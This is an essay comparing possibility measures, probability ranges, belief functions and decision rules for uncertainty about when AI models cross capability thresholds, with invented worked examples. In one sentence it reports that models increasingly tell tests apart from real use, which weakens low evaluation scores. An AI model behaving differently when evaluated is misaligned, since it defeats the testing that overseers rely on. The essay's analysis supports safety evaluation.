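# Possibility Measures and Probability Ranges for Uncertainty about AI Capability Thresholds

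## The question and two ways to write down uncertainty

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which an AI developer or regulator holds that a model needs stronger safeguards. The usual example is the ability to give a beginner real help in making a biological weapon. Someone has to judge when a model will reach the threshold, or whether one already has. People usually state that judgement as a single probability, but those who think they know too little to name one have two alternatives. The simpler is a range of probabilities, such as 10% to 40%. The other is possibility theory, which the French computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade have developed since the 1980s. It gives each event two degrees, one for how possible it is and one for how certain it is.

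Forecasters like to start with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a class of similar past cases. An insurer pricing fire cover, for example, can count fires across thousands of houses. Capability thresholds offer no such class, because each threshold is crossed for the first time only once, and later crossings by other models come too late to inform the forecast. The first model to cross is also a new kind of system, so the failures of its predecessors are weak evidence about it. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) attributes to the English economist G. L. S. Shackle the view that probability suits only trials that people can repeat, like throws of a die, or single events that they can pool, like insurance claims. On this view, probability does not suit a first crossing, which people can neither repeat nor pool.

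Capability thresholds also change over time, partly on purpose. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements. The idea that thresholds should be "future-proof", which the researchers took to mean frequently updated, scored 1.47 on a scale from −2 to 2. Frequent updating may be sensible policy, but it prevents a usable record of past cases from building up.

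Trends in test scores can partly substitute for a base rate, but a trend line is a model that assumes the trend will continue. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Deep uncertainty is the situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. One participant in a public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their survey wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

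### When, whether, and what the words mean

People who say they are unsure about a threshold may be unsure about three different things.

They may not know *when* a model will first cross it. This is a forecast, and time will settle it.

They may not know *whether* an existing model has crossed it. Testing might settle this, though the passage of time alone would not. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Ruling the threshold in would have taken a demonstration that the models could give such help, which the companies did not have. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a low score is weaker evidence of low ability than it looks.

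And they may not know what the *wording* means. How much help is "meaningful", and who is a novice? Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model has crossed. Even the term "capability threshold" has this trouble. Schuett and colleagues defined it for their participants in terms of capabilities together with adequate mitigations, and warned that other people use it for capabilities alone, with mitigations as the response to a crossing. (The second sense is the one meant here.)

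Dubois and Prade (2013) illustrate this kind of vagueness with the sentence "Mary is young" in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, a 1980s conference paper that went online much later. One person might draw the line at 25 and another at 35. If Mary is 30, the sentence is partly true, even for someone who knows her age, so a degree of truth differs from a degree of uncertainty. Likewise, if a model raises a novice's chance of success from 10% to 15%, it may be only partly true that the help is meaningful, even if everyone accepts those figures. More testing will not fix that, though a better definition of "meaningful" could.

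### Randomness and ignorance

Dubois (2019), in *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories*, distinguishes two origins of uncertainty, variability and incompleteness. The result of a die throw is uncertain because throws vary, whereas the date when AI first crosses a capability threshold is uncertain largely because people lack information. Much of the case for going beyond single probabilities depends on this distinction.

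Dubois and Prade make the point by comparing a coin nobody has tested with one that has been tossed a million times and landed heads and tails equally often. Both cases suggest a probability of 0.5 for heads, so a gambler is equally unsure of the next toss. But the gambler knows nearly everything about the tested coin and nothing about the other. The difference matters in practice because more evidence can reduce ignorance but can do little to reduce randomness.

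Ten heads in a row should move the 0.5 for the untested coin a long way and the 0.5 for the tested coin hardly at all. A defender of single probabilities can correctly point to this difference, but a reader who sees only "0.5" cannot tell which kind it is.

The same paper has a second objection, about a horse race, that also applies to dates. Suppose a forecaster has no idea whether a crossing will come by the end of 2028, and writes 50%. The forecaster has no idea about the end of 2029 either, and writes 50% again. Together, these answers give a crossing *during* 2029 a probability of zero, which is a strong claim that the forecaster has no basis for.

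The standard fix is to list mutually exclusive outcomes and divide the probability evenly among them, but the answer then depends on the list. With the outcomes 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030 and "later or never", a crossing by the end of 2028 gets a probability of 2/5, or 40%. Splitting the last outcome into 2031–2035, after 2035, and never lowers that probability to 2/7, about 29%, although nobody has learned anything. Dubois and Prade accept the even division for games of chance, where everyone knows how many faces the die has. The objection applies only where a forecaster has no real grounds for uneven probabilities.

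### Ranges and sets of probabilities

A single probability P(A) is a number from 0 to 1. If A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). Hence P(not A) = 1 − P(A), so the probability of an event also determines the probability of its opposite.

A probability range gives the event a lower and an upper probability. Subtracting each from 1 gives the range for the opposite event, so 10% to 40% for a crossing by the end of 2027 means 60% to 90% for no crossing by then. If the two ends are equal, the range is an ordinary probability. A range from 0 to 1 is called vacuous because it carries no information. Philosophers also use ranges for credences, which are personal degrees of belief. Mahtani gives the example of a person whose credence is (0.1, 0.4) in one claim and (0.01, 0.05) in another, about midsummer's day in London.

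A set of probabilities, also called a credal set, holds more detail. It contains every probability distribution over the outcomes that is compatible with what the forecaster knows. The lower probability of an event is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. *Imprecise probability*, an entry in the online mathematical encyclopedia nLab, also requires the set to be closed and convex. Convex means that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

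The idea dates back to at least 1921, when John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* that it is not always possible to give a probability a numerical value, or even to compare two probabilities numerically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. The philosopher Isaac Levi, in work of 1974 and 1980, represented a person's state of belief by a set of probability distributions. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gave the field its name and tied lower and upper probabilities to betting. For a ticket that pays one dollar if an event happens, Walley interprets the lower probability as the highest price at which a person is sure to buy and the upper probability as the lowest price at which they are sure to sell. Someone with the range 0.1 to 0.4 buys below 10 cents, sells above 40 cents,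 and may decline to trade in between.

### Possibility and necessity

Possibility theory begins with the outcomes one at a time. A possibility distribution, written π, gives each outcome a degree from 0 to 1, where 0 means impossible given what the forecaster knows and 1 means fully possible. At least one outcome must have degree 1, since one of them has to happen. Several may have it, and if all of them do, the forecaster is completely ignorant. Dubois and Prade, in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, a survey from 2025, build two measures on this, one for the possibility Π of an event and one for its necessity N:

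- Π(A) is the highest π among the outcomes in A.
- N(A) = 1 − Π(not A).
- Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)).
- N(A and B) = min(N(A), N(B)).

An event is as possible as its most possible outcome, whereas its probability is the sum of its outcomes' probabilities. Its necessity, or degree of certainty, is the degree to which its opposite is impossible. The possibilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1 or more, and their necessities sum to 1 or less, so possibility and necessity are both non-additive measures. Some outcome always has possibility 1, so either the event or its opposite does too. An event must therefore be fully possible to be certain to any degree, a restriction that ordinary probability ranges do not have.

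There is no equally simple rule for the possibility of "A and B". It can never exceed the smaller of the two possibilities, but it may be well below it. For example, a first crossing in 2028 and a first crossing in 2029 may each be quite possible, but they cannot both happen. Dubois and Prade complain that Peter Cheeseman, a defender of pure probability, attacked possibility theory for a "min rule" it does not contain, under which the possibility of "A and B" always equals the smaller of the two.

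The max and min rules use only the order of the degrees of possibility, so the degrees need not be measurements. A forecaster can use an ordered list of words, from "impossible" to "fully possible", and 0.7 may mean only "above 0.5".

Shackle developed most of this first, between about 1940 and 1970, starting from surprise instead of possibility. He asked the kind of question businesspeople ask: how surprised would I be if this happened, supposing I still saw the world as I do now? The answer is a degree of potential surprise, from zero for what seems perfectly possible up to a maximum for what seems out of the question. An event is as surprising as the least surprising way it could happen, so the maximum rule for possibility becomes a minimum rule for surprise. Shackle wanted a measure that could handle outcomes nobody had thought of. Derbyshire explains why with an example from Feduzi and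 Runde, in which a woman draws a yellow ball from an urn she believes holds only red and black ones. If she gave yellow probability zero, no updating rule can raise it, and she has to start again with a new list of outcomes. She could have reserved some probability for "anything else", but she would have had to decide how much. With potential surprise, she can give the new outcome its own degree and leave the others unchanged.

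Lotfi Zadeh, the Berkeley computer scientist who invented fuzzy sets, coined the name "theory of possibility". Membership in a fuzzy set is a matter of degree. The fuzzy number "about 5", for example, includes 5 fully and other numbers less the further they are from 5. In *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (1978), Zadeh proposed that a vague sentence sets up a possibility distribution. If 28 fits the word "young" to degree 0.7, then for someone told only that John is young, the possibility that John is 28 should be 0.7. The paper's best-known example is the number of eggs Hans ate for breakfast. Hans can easily eat three, so three has possibility 1, but he rarely does, so its probability is 0.1. Six eggs have possibility 0.6 and probability 0. High possibility does not imply high probability, although anything impossible must also be improbable. As Dubois and Prade observe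 in *Possibility Theory and Its Applications* (2015), possibility in the egg example is about how easily Hans can do something, whereas Shackle's surprise is about what a person finds plausible. The second meaning is the relevant one for thresholds, where π is the degree to which a value is consistent with what the forecaster knows.

Dubois and Prade's book *Possibility Theory* (1988) turned these pieces into a general theory of uncertainty that pairs possibility with necessity and does not have to start from vague language. Its governing principle is that nobody may rule out a hypothesis they do not know to be impossible, so every degree of possibility should be as high as the evidence allows. Their work also connects the theory to belief functions, which the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in 1976. A belief function spreads a total weight of 1 over *sets* of outcomes. The Belief in an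 event is the weight on sets that lie wholly inside it, and its Plausibility is the weight on sets that overlap it. If the sets nest inside one another, Belief is a necessity measure and Plausibility is a possibility measure.

### An example: the year of first crossing

This example assumes that a threshold has fixed wording, that no model has crossed it by the end of 2026, and that everyone will recognise the crossing when it happens. The only open question is when that will be. One forecaster answers with possibilities and another with probability ranges. All their numbers are invented. No published work appears to apply possibility theory itself to AI thresholds, so the possibility figures only illustrate a method.

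The possibility forecaster rates 2028 as fully possible and the other dates as less possible. For each year, the range forecaster gives a range for the probability that the threshold will be crossed by the end of that year.

| Year of first crossing | Possibility π of that year | Crossing by the end of the year: [N, Π] | Crossing by the end of the year: probability range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.4 | [0, 0.4] | [0.1, 0.4] |
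| 2028 | 1 | [0.3, 1] | [0.3, 0.7] |
| 2029 | 0.7 | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 0.85] |
| 2030 | 0.5 | [0.7, 1] | [0.7, 0.95] |
| Later or never | 0.3 | | |

The [N, Π] column follows from the π column. For each year, Π is the highest degree up to and including that year, and N is 1 minus the highest degree among the outcomes that remain:

- By the end of 2027: Π = 0.4, and N = 1 − max(1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3) = 0.
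- By the end of 2028: Π = max(0.4, 1) = 1, and N = 1 − max(0.7, 0.5, 0.3) = 0.3.
- By the end of 2029: Π = 1, and N = 1 − max(0.5, 0.3) = 0.5.
- By the end of 2030: Π = 1, and N = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

Belief functions give the same answers. The gaps between successive degrees become weights on nested sets: 0.3 on 2028 alone, 0.2 on 2028–2029, 0.1 on 2028–2030, 0.1 on 2027–2030 and the remaining 0.3 on everything, including "later or never". Only the first two sets lie wholly within the years up to 2029, and their weights sum to 0.5, which is the necessity in the table.

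The range forecaster's four ranges describe a set of probability distributions. One distribution in the set gives 20% to 2027, 30% to 2028, 20% to 2029, 15% to 2030 and 15% to later or never, since its running totals of 20%, 50%, 70% and 85% all fall within the ranges. A distribution that gives 50% to 2027 is not in the set. From 2028 on, the lower ends in the two columns are equal by design.

Both forecasters can also answer questions the table does not list. For a first crossing during 2029, the possibility forecaster has Π = 0.7 and N = 0, because another year is fully possible. The range forecaster gives a probability between 0 and 0.55, because the running total might not rise at all that year, or it might rise from 0.3, the lowest figure allowed for 2028, to 0.85, the highest allowed for 2029.

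"Later or never" serves as Shackle's catch-all, and it covers odd cases, such as a developer withdrawing the threshold before any model reaches it. Suppose the possibility forecaster grows less sure of the list and raises that entry from 0.3 to 0.6. The degrees for the four named years stay the same, as Shackle wanted, but some necessities fall. The necessity of a crossing by the end of 2029 drops from 0.5 to 0.4, and that of a crossing by the end of 2030 drops from 0.7 to 0.4.

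## What the mathematics says each representation can express

One forecaster in the example gives degrees of possibility, and the other gives bounds on probability. The two answers are comparable because every numerical possibility measure also describes a set of probability distributions. Anyone can check whether a given distribution over the five outcomes fits each forecaster's numbers.

### A possibility measure as a set of probabilities

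A possibility measure Π determines a set of probability distributions, namely every P with P(A) ≤ Π(A) for every event A. Dubois and Prade (2015) explain in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions* that this set is never empty. The lowest probability that any member assigns to A is N(A) and the highest is Π(A), so the pair [N, Π] is a probability range.

Five outcomes make 30 events to check, not counting the certain event and the impossible one, but four checks are enough. A distribution belongs to the possibility forecaster's set if it gives

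- at least 0.3 to 2028,
- at least 0.5 to 2028–2029,
- at least 0.6 to 2028–2030, and
- at least 0.7 to 2027–2030.

Each of these periods contains the one before it. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki, 2008) gives the general rule that P belongs to the set exactly when, for every level α, the outcomes with π above α have a total probability of at least 1 − α.

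To prove this, first suppose P never exceeds Π. The outcomes with π at most α form an event whose possibility is at most α, so its probability is also at most α, and the other outcomes have total probability at least 1 − α. Conversely, suppose P meets all the minimums, and let A be any event with possibility α. Every outcome in A has π at most α. The outcomes with π above α have total probability at least 1 − α, so P(A) ≤ α = Π(A).

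*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) describes the same set of distributions using the weights on nested sets from the belief-function version of the example. According to the paper, the distributions in the set are exactly those produced by dividing each weight among the outcomes in its nested set. The probability of 2027 is highest when 2027 receives all the weight available to it, which is 0.1 from 2027–2030 and 0.3 from the set of all outcomes. The total is 0.4, the possibility of 2027 in the table.

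The rule also works in reverse, so forecasters can derive degrees of possibility from statements of confidence. An expert may find the question "how possible is 2030?" unclear but be willing to say "I am at least 50% sure it will be 2028 or 2029." Dubois and Prade turn each such statement into a possibility distribution, with degree 1 inside the period and 1 minus the confidence outside it. Each outcome then gets the lowest degree any statement gives it. For 2030, the 30% statement about 2028 gives 0.7 and the 50% statement about 2028–2029 gives 0.5, so π is 0.5, as in the table. An expert who gives a 50% interval of 2028–2030 and a 90% interval of 2027–2034 has therefore already supplied a possibility distribution, with degree 1 in the inner interval, 0.5 in the rest of the outer one, and 0.1 everywhere else.

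### What one possibility distribution cannot say

Since either an event or its opposite is always fully possible, every event A has Π(A) = 1 or N(A) = 0.

Every range from a possibility distribution starts at 0 or ends at 1, so a possibility distribution cannot express "between 10% and 40%". The possibility forecaster has to choose between [0, 0.4], which loses the lower bound, and [0.1, 1], which loses the upper bound. In the example, the possibility forecaster kept the upper bound, so the first row of the table has [0, 0.4] next to the range forecaster's [0.1, 0.4]. Losing the lower bound matters for safety because "at least 10%" may be the part of the judgement that a developer needs to hear.

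Dubois and Prade plot the certainty of an event on one axis and the certainty of its opposite on the other. The two sum to at most 1, so all states of knowledge lie in a right-angled triangle. Single probabilities lie on the sloping side, where the two certainties sum to exactly 1. Possibility measures lie on the two axes, because one of the certainties is always 0. Total ignorance is the corner where both are 0. The range 10% to 40% has coordinates 0.1 and 0.6, which lie inside the triangle, so neither a single probability nor a possibility measure can represent it.

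A possibility distribution cannot describe a fair coin. The closest approximation makes heads fully possible and tails possible to degree 0.5. This puts the probability of heads between 50% and 100%, even though the coin doesn't favour heads.

It would be natural to guess that the possibility forecaster is just a vaguer version of the range forecaster, so that one set of distributions contains the other. Three distributions show that this is wrong:

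| 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never | Fits the possibility measure? | Fits the ranges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |

Assigning probability 1 to a crossing in 2028 is consistent with the possibility measure, since 2028 is fully possible, but not with the range forecaster's minimum probability of 0.1 for a crossing by the end of 2027. The distribution in the middle row has cumulative probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.85 and 0.95, all within the ranges. But the possibility measure rules it out, because it gives "2027 or 2029" a probability of 0.85, which exceeds that event's possibility of max(0.4, 0.7) = 0.7.

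The sets differ because only the possibility forecaster favours a particular year. That forecaster gives 2028 a probability of at least 0.3, while the range forecaster's bounds on cumulative probabilities allow 2028 any probability from 0 to 0.6.

### Belief functions and probability boxes

A list of lower and upper bounds on running totals is called a probability box, or p-box. The range forecaster's four ranges form a p-box. Destercke and colleagues note that p-boxes give faithful bounds on the probability that a quantity passes a threshold, but much worse ones on the probability that it stays near some reference value. Possibility distributions have the opposite strength because they consist of nested sets around a best guess. Most policy questions about capability thresholds are about whether something will pass a threshold by some date, which favours the p-box.

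Belief functions can express both possibility measures and probability ranges. To represent "10% to 40%" for a crossing by the end of 2027, a belief function assigns weight 0.1 to "crossing by then", 0.6 to "no crossing by then", and 0.3 to the set containing both outcomes. The Belief in a crossing is then 0.1, and its Plausibility is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. No possibility measure matches this, because the sets it gives weight to must be nested, and neither "crossing by then" nor "no crossing by then" contains the other.

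Destercke and colleagues place the representations in order of generality. Every possibility measure and every p-box corresponds to some belief function, and every belief function corresponds to a set of probabilities. Possibility measures and p-boxes sit side by side, with neither including the other. The simpler representations also ask for fewer numbers:

| Representation | What the forecaster supplies | Numbers needed for five outcomes | Can it give "10% to 40%" by the end of 2027? |
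|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility distribution | A degree for each outcome | 4 | No |
| P-box | Two bounds on each running total | 8 | Yes |
| Belief function | Weights on sets of outcomes | Up to 30 | Yes |
| Set of probabilities | Any constraints at all | No fixed number | Yes |

(A possibility distribution needs four numbers and not five because one outcome must have degree 1.)

There is also a way around the restriction that keeps possibility distributions, which is to use two of them. Destercke and colleagues prove that any p-box is the overlap of two possibility measures' sets. For the range forecaster, the two distributions are

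- 0.4, 0.7, 0.85, 0.95, 1, which carries the ceilings, and
- 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, which carries the floors.

For a crossing by the end of 2027, the ceilings distribution gives [0, 0.4] and the floors distribution gives [0.1, 1], so together they give [0.1, 0.4]. A single distribution can't express this range, because its ranges must start at 0 or end at 1, but a suitable pair can. However, the pair needs as many numbers as the p-box, and its upper probabilities no longer follow the max rule, so a forecaster willing to use a pair may as well write down the ranges.

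Belief functions also cannot express some kinds of uncertainty. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, describes two fair coin tosses whose connection is unknown. The second toss might copy the first, reverse it or be independent of it. The probability of two heads is therefore between 0 and 1/2, and the probability of at least one head is between 1/2 and 1. In any belief function, the lower probabilities of "both" and "at least one" sum to at least as much as the lower probabilities of the two separate events. Here the first sum is 1/2 and the second is 1, so no belief function can represent these probabilities. The same would be true of two capability thresholds with a 50% chance each and an unknown connection.

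Even a full list of ranges can lose information that a set of probabilities keeps. In another of Walley's examples, someone judges that a football team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The distributions that satisfy all three judgements give ranges of 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw and 0 to 1/3 for a loss. But those ranges also allow probabilities of 5/12 for a win, 1/4 for a draw and 1/3 for a loss, which makes a loss more probable than a draw. A forecaster who thinks only that "2028 is at least as likely as 2029" should likewise state the comparison itself, because ranges for the two years would lose it.

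*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies general sets of probabilities to AI compliance thresholds. In its model, a regulator sees only test results and wants every non-compliant company to stay out of the market and every compliant one to stay in. The paper proves that the regulator can achieve this exactly when the non-compliant distributions of test results form a closed, convex set. If the set is not convex, a company can pass by switching at random between two failing models. Rules that fail a company for missing any one of several standards usually violate this condition. The sets describe how test results vary rather than what anyone believes about a threshold being crossed.

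### Does ignorance call for possibility theory?

Dubois and Prade's horse-race example showed that an even division of probability depends on how a forecaster lists the outcomes. For a continuous quantity, it depends on the choice of scale. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster knows only that the crossing will come between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030, and that the computing power used in the largest training run will quadruple each year. Spreading probability evenly over dates gives a 50% chance of a crossing by the end of 2028.

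The forecaster could just as well spread the probability evenly over the amount of training compute at which the crossing happens. Compute grows 16-fold in the first two years and 256-fold over all four, so a crossing by the end of 2028 gets a probability of (16 − 1)/(256 − 1), or about 6%. Spreading the probability evenly over dates gives 50%, even though each date in this example corresponds to exactly one amount of compute and the forecaster therefore knows equally little about both.

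Possibility theory can easily represent this case. The forecaster gives every date in the period a possibility of 1, which also gives every amount of compute in the corresponding interval a possibility of 1. On either scale, a crossing by the end of 2028 has Π = 1 and N = 0.

A probability range from 0 to 1 expresses complete ignorance just as a possibility measure does. In *Possibilistic inferential models*, a review of his approach using possibility measures, the statistician Ryan Martin (2025) imagines being asked for the probability of a hypothesis he knows nothing about and answers "between 0 and 1". *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996) also points out that π = 1 everywhere corresponds to vacuous lower and upper probabilities. The argument from ignorance is therefore a good reason not to use one probability for everything, but it doesn't favor possibility theory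 over ranges.

Defenders of single probabilities can reply that a forecaster who thinks progress depends on *doublings* of compute has a reason to spread probability evenly over doublings, which brings the answer back to 50%. This reply is sensible, but it relies on knowing something about how progress works. Harold Jeffreys, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, looked for default distributions that people could justify without pretending to describe ignorance. Martin reports that statisticians still do not agree on which defaults are right, and concedes that people rarely know literally nothing. Someone with years of test scores and a trend line would discard that evidence by giving a vacuous answer.

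Martin also argues against single probabilities using a theorem that Balch and colleagues published in 2019. It applies to methods that turn data into a continuous probability distribution over an unknown quantity. For any probability high enough to count as confidence, and any error rate below 100%, there is some false hypothesis to which the method gives at least that probability more often than that rate. Some of these hypotheses are trivial, such as "the value is not exactly 3", but Martin says that many look innocuous. Because the theorem is about using a method repeatedly on fresh data, it is more relevant to the analysis of capability tests than to a one-off forecast of a date.

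### Walley's objection, and what a degree means

Walley thinks possibility measures are too specialized to be a general account of uncertainty. In 1999 he ranked eight kinds of model by generality and put possibility measures last. He objects to the missing lower or upper probability bound, and also to the max and min rules, because they force conclusions that the evidence may not support.

Suppose two logically independent events each have an upper probability of 1/2. Walley points out that the upper probability that at least one happens could consistently be anything from 1/2 to 1, but a possibility measure makes it 1/2. He also imagines two independent witnesses, each with a credibility of 1/2, who report different events. It seems reasonable to be certain of both events to degree 1/4, but the min rule for necessity measures makes it 1/2, as if the witnesses were sure to be either both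 reliable or both unreliable. Anyone who uses one possibility measure to track a biological threshold and a cyber threshold accepts both of these constraints on how the two combine.

Walley also complains that nobody has explained what the degrees mean. He found that Zadeh, in successive examples from one paper, counted a probability of 80% as "likely" to degree 0.9 and then to degree 0.5, without giving a reason for either figure. Walley doubts that anyone could give a reason until somebody explains what the degrees measure.

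Walley's own solution is to give degrees of possibility the same betting meaning as his upper probabilities, so that 0.4 is a lowest selling price of 40 cents. Possibility measures then become a special kind of upper probability. Walley is happy to use them where they fit, and he thinks they fit vague words like "young" and "tall" rather well.

Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001), in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*, concede that numerical possibility theory had few such definitions. They say one solution is to drop the numbers and keep only the order, which is all that the max and min rules use. Dubois and Prade think people find it more natural to rank their beliefs than to give them truly numerical degrees. They distinguish five kinds of scale, from a bare ranking to genuine numbers between 0 and 1. A bare ranking can show which event is least possible, but not whether that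 event is impossible.

The ordinal reading answers Walley's question about meaning, but it limits how the numbers can be used. If 0.4 means only "less than 0.5", then the possibility measure no longer describes a set of probabilities, and nobody can compare it with a policy that applies at a probability of 10%. Two forecasters who both write "fairly possible" may also mean different things, and no bet would reveal the difference. The ordinal reading suits a developer who wants to rank scenarios, but not one who has to combine the judgement with costs or frequencies.

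Dubois and colleagues also offer a betting interpretation of possibility. They ask for ordinary betting probabilities and then find the least committed state of belief that could lie behind them, which is a possibility distribution. The possibility of an outcome x is the sum, over all outcomes y, of the smaller of p(x) and p(y). Equal probabilities of 0.2 on five outcomes give each a possibility of 5 × 0.2 = 1, which represents total ignorance. The betting probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15 give possibilities of 0.9, 1, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.75. However, a person who *knows* that five outcomes have equal chances would also be represented as totally ignorant, so the method is a cautious convention for interpreting other people's bets and does not reveal what they know.

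Degrees of possibility can also stand for the orders of magnitude of small probabilities. If one event has a probability of around one in a thousand and another of around one in a million, the probability that either happens is still around one in a thousand. Taking the larger of the two values, as the max rule does, is therefore a good approximation for rare events.

### Vague thresholds and fuzzy numbers

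So far the wording of the threshold has been fixed. Now suppose a policy calls for stronger safeguards when a model gives novices "meaningful" help, and a trial measures that help as uplift, the factor by which the model multiplies novices' success rate. The trial suggests an uplift of about 2.5, and the policy's readers take "meaningful" to be about 5. The figures are again invented, and no developer is known to apply fuzzy numbers this way.

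A triangular fuzzy number has a lowest, a central and a highest value. Let the uplift be (1.8, 2.5, 4) and the threshold be (3, 5, 7). The uplift's degree rises in a straight line from 0 at 1.8 to 1 at 2.5, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 4.

How possible is it that the uplift reaches the threshold? The usual calculation considers every pair of an uplift and a threshold, and treats a pair as no more possible than its less possible member. It then looks for the best pair in which the uplift is at least as high as the threshold. That pair lies where the falling side of the uplift meets the rising side of the threshold:

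(4 − x)/1.5 = (x − 3)/2, so x ≈ 3.57.

Both degrees there are about 0.29, so the possibility of exceedance is also about 0.29. Its necessity is 0 because an uplift of 2.5 and a threshold of 5 are both fully possible, and in that case the uplift is below the threshold.

Giving the policy a sharp threshold changes the possibility of exceedance, even though the measurement stays the same. If the threshold for "meaningful" is exactly 5, the possibility drops to 0, since the uplift cannot be above 4. If it is exactly 3, the possibility rises to (4 − 3)/1.5, or about 0.67.

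The 0.29 comes from the rule of taking the smaller degree. Walley warns that this rule can give a different result from the bounds that follow from the two separate sets of probabilities, as it does here. The uplift never exceeds 4, so it can reach the threshold only if the threshold is 4 or less, which has possibility 0.5. If nobody knows how errors in the measurement relate to the meaning of the threshold, the upper probability of exceedance is 0.5. If the two are independent, it is 1/6, or about 0.17. So 0.29 is not a bound on the probability without a further assumption, and a reader who treats it as one could underestimate or overestimate the risk.

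The degrees for the threshold also need a source. Dubois and Prade accept their opponent Cheeseman's definition of vagueness as uncertainty about meaning that a probability distribution over possible meanings can represent. The degree to which 30 counts as "young" is then the share of people who include 30 among the ages the word covers. For "meaningful uplift", each reader would name a minimum, and the degree of an uplift of 4 would be the share of readers whose minimum is 4 or less. The answers "3 or more", "4 or more" and so on are nested, so they give a possibility distribution. Walley gets one for "Mary is young" without fuzzy sets, by putting lower bounds on the probability that she is under each age. So fuzzy sets are a convenient notation for vague wording, but probability ranges can represent it too.

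In many cases a better definition would be more useful than either. In a 2011 interview in Mathware & Soft Computing Magazine, Zadeh defended degrees of membership by imagining that nobody could define "tall", although people could still say how tall someone seems. But the developer or regulator who wrote a capability threshold can define it. If they mean a fivefold uplift, they can say so, which removes the 0.29.

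Regulators may have reasons not to set a sharp threshold. With a line at 5, an uplift of 4.9 would not call for stronger safeguards, and they would still have to define "novice" and "success". They may also want wording that will still apply to new kinds of test. Until they settle on a definition, a developer can at least report the result under several readings of the threshold. In this example, "possibility 0.67 if the line is 3, and 0 if it is 5" is more informative than 0.29, because it shows the people who wrote the policy that they need to decide where the line is.

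## Decision rules tried on one safeguards decision

At the start of 2027, a developer must decide whether to add stronger safeguards to its models or wait a year. Adding them brings a loss of 8 whether or not a model crosses the threshold by the end of 2027. Waiting brings a loss of 100 if a model crosses it and no loss otherwise. The figures are hypothetical and assume that the safeguards would prevent the whole loss of 100.

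A developer with a single probability p of a crossing can compare expected losses, which are averages weighted by probability. Waiting has an expected loss of 100p, so acting is better only if p is above 8%. The two forecasters in the running example do not give a single p. With the possibility forecaster's [0, 0.4] for a crossing by the end of 2027, the expected loss from waiting is between 0 and 40. With the range forecaster's 10% to 40%, it is between 10 and 40.

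Every distribution in the range forecaster's set puts the probability of a crossing above 8%, so the developer should act whichever distribution is right. Some distributions in the possibility forecaster's set put it above 8% and others below, so the developer needs a rule for choosing when the distributions disagree. Decision theorists have proposed several.

### Rules for sets of probabilities

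A cautious developer chooses the option whose highest expected loss is smallest. Under either forecast, the highest expected loss is 40 for waiting and 8 for acting, so the developer acts. Theorists who count in gains call this rule Γ-maximin, where Γ is the set of distributions. An optimistic developer chooses the option whose lowest expected loss is smallest. Under the possibility measure, the lowest expected loss for waiting is 0, so the developer waits. Under the ranges, it is 10, which is more than the 8 for acting, so the developer acts.

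The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives weight w to the worst case and 1 − w to the best. Under the possibility measure, waiting scores 40w, so the developer acts if w is above 0.2. Under the ranges, waiting scores 10 + 30w, which is more than the score of 8 for acting whatever the weight, so the developer always acts.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) describes minimax regret alongside the other rules. For each distribution, the developer calculates each option's regret, which is how much worse it is than the best option available, and then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. If p is 0, acting has a regret of 8. If p is 0.4, waiting has an expected loss of 40 and acting a loss of 8, so waiting has a regret of 32. The developer therefore acts under the possibility measure. Under the ranges, acting is always the better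 option, so it has no regret.

Three more rules only screen options out, and may leave several standing. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, defines them for gains. For losses they become:

- Interval dominance excludes an option if its lowest expected loss is above another option's highest.
- Maximality excludes an option if some other option has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set.
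- E-admissibility excludes an option unless it is best, or joint best, under at least one distribution in the set.

All three rules exclude waiting under the probability ranges. Under the possibility measure, they permit both options, because waiting is best if p is 0 and acting is best if p is 0.4.

| Rule | Choice under the possibility measure | Choice under the ranges | Cost below which the developer must act (possibility / ranges) |
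|---|---|---|---|
| Least upper expected loss (cautious) | Act | Act | 40 / 40 |
| Least lower expected loss (optimistic) | Wait | Act | 0 / 10 |
| Hurwicz, weight w on the worst case | Act if w > 0.2 | Act | 40w / 10 + 30w |
| Minimax regret | Act | Act | 20 / 25 |
| Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility | Either | Act | 0 / 10 |

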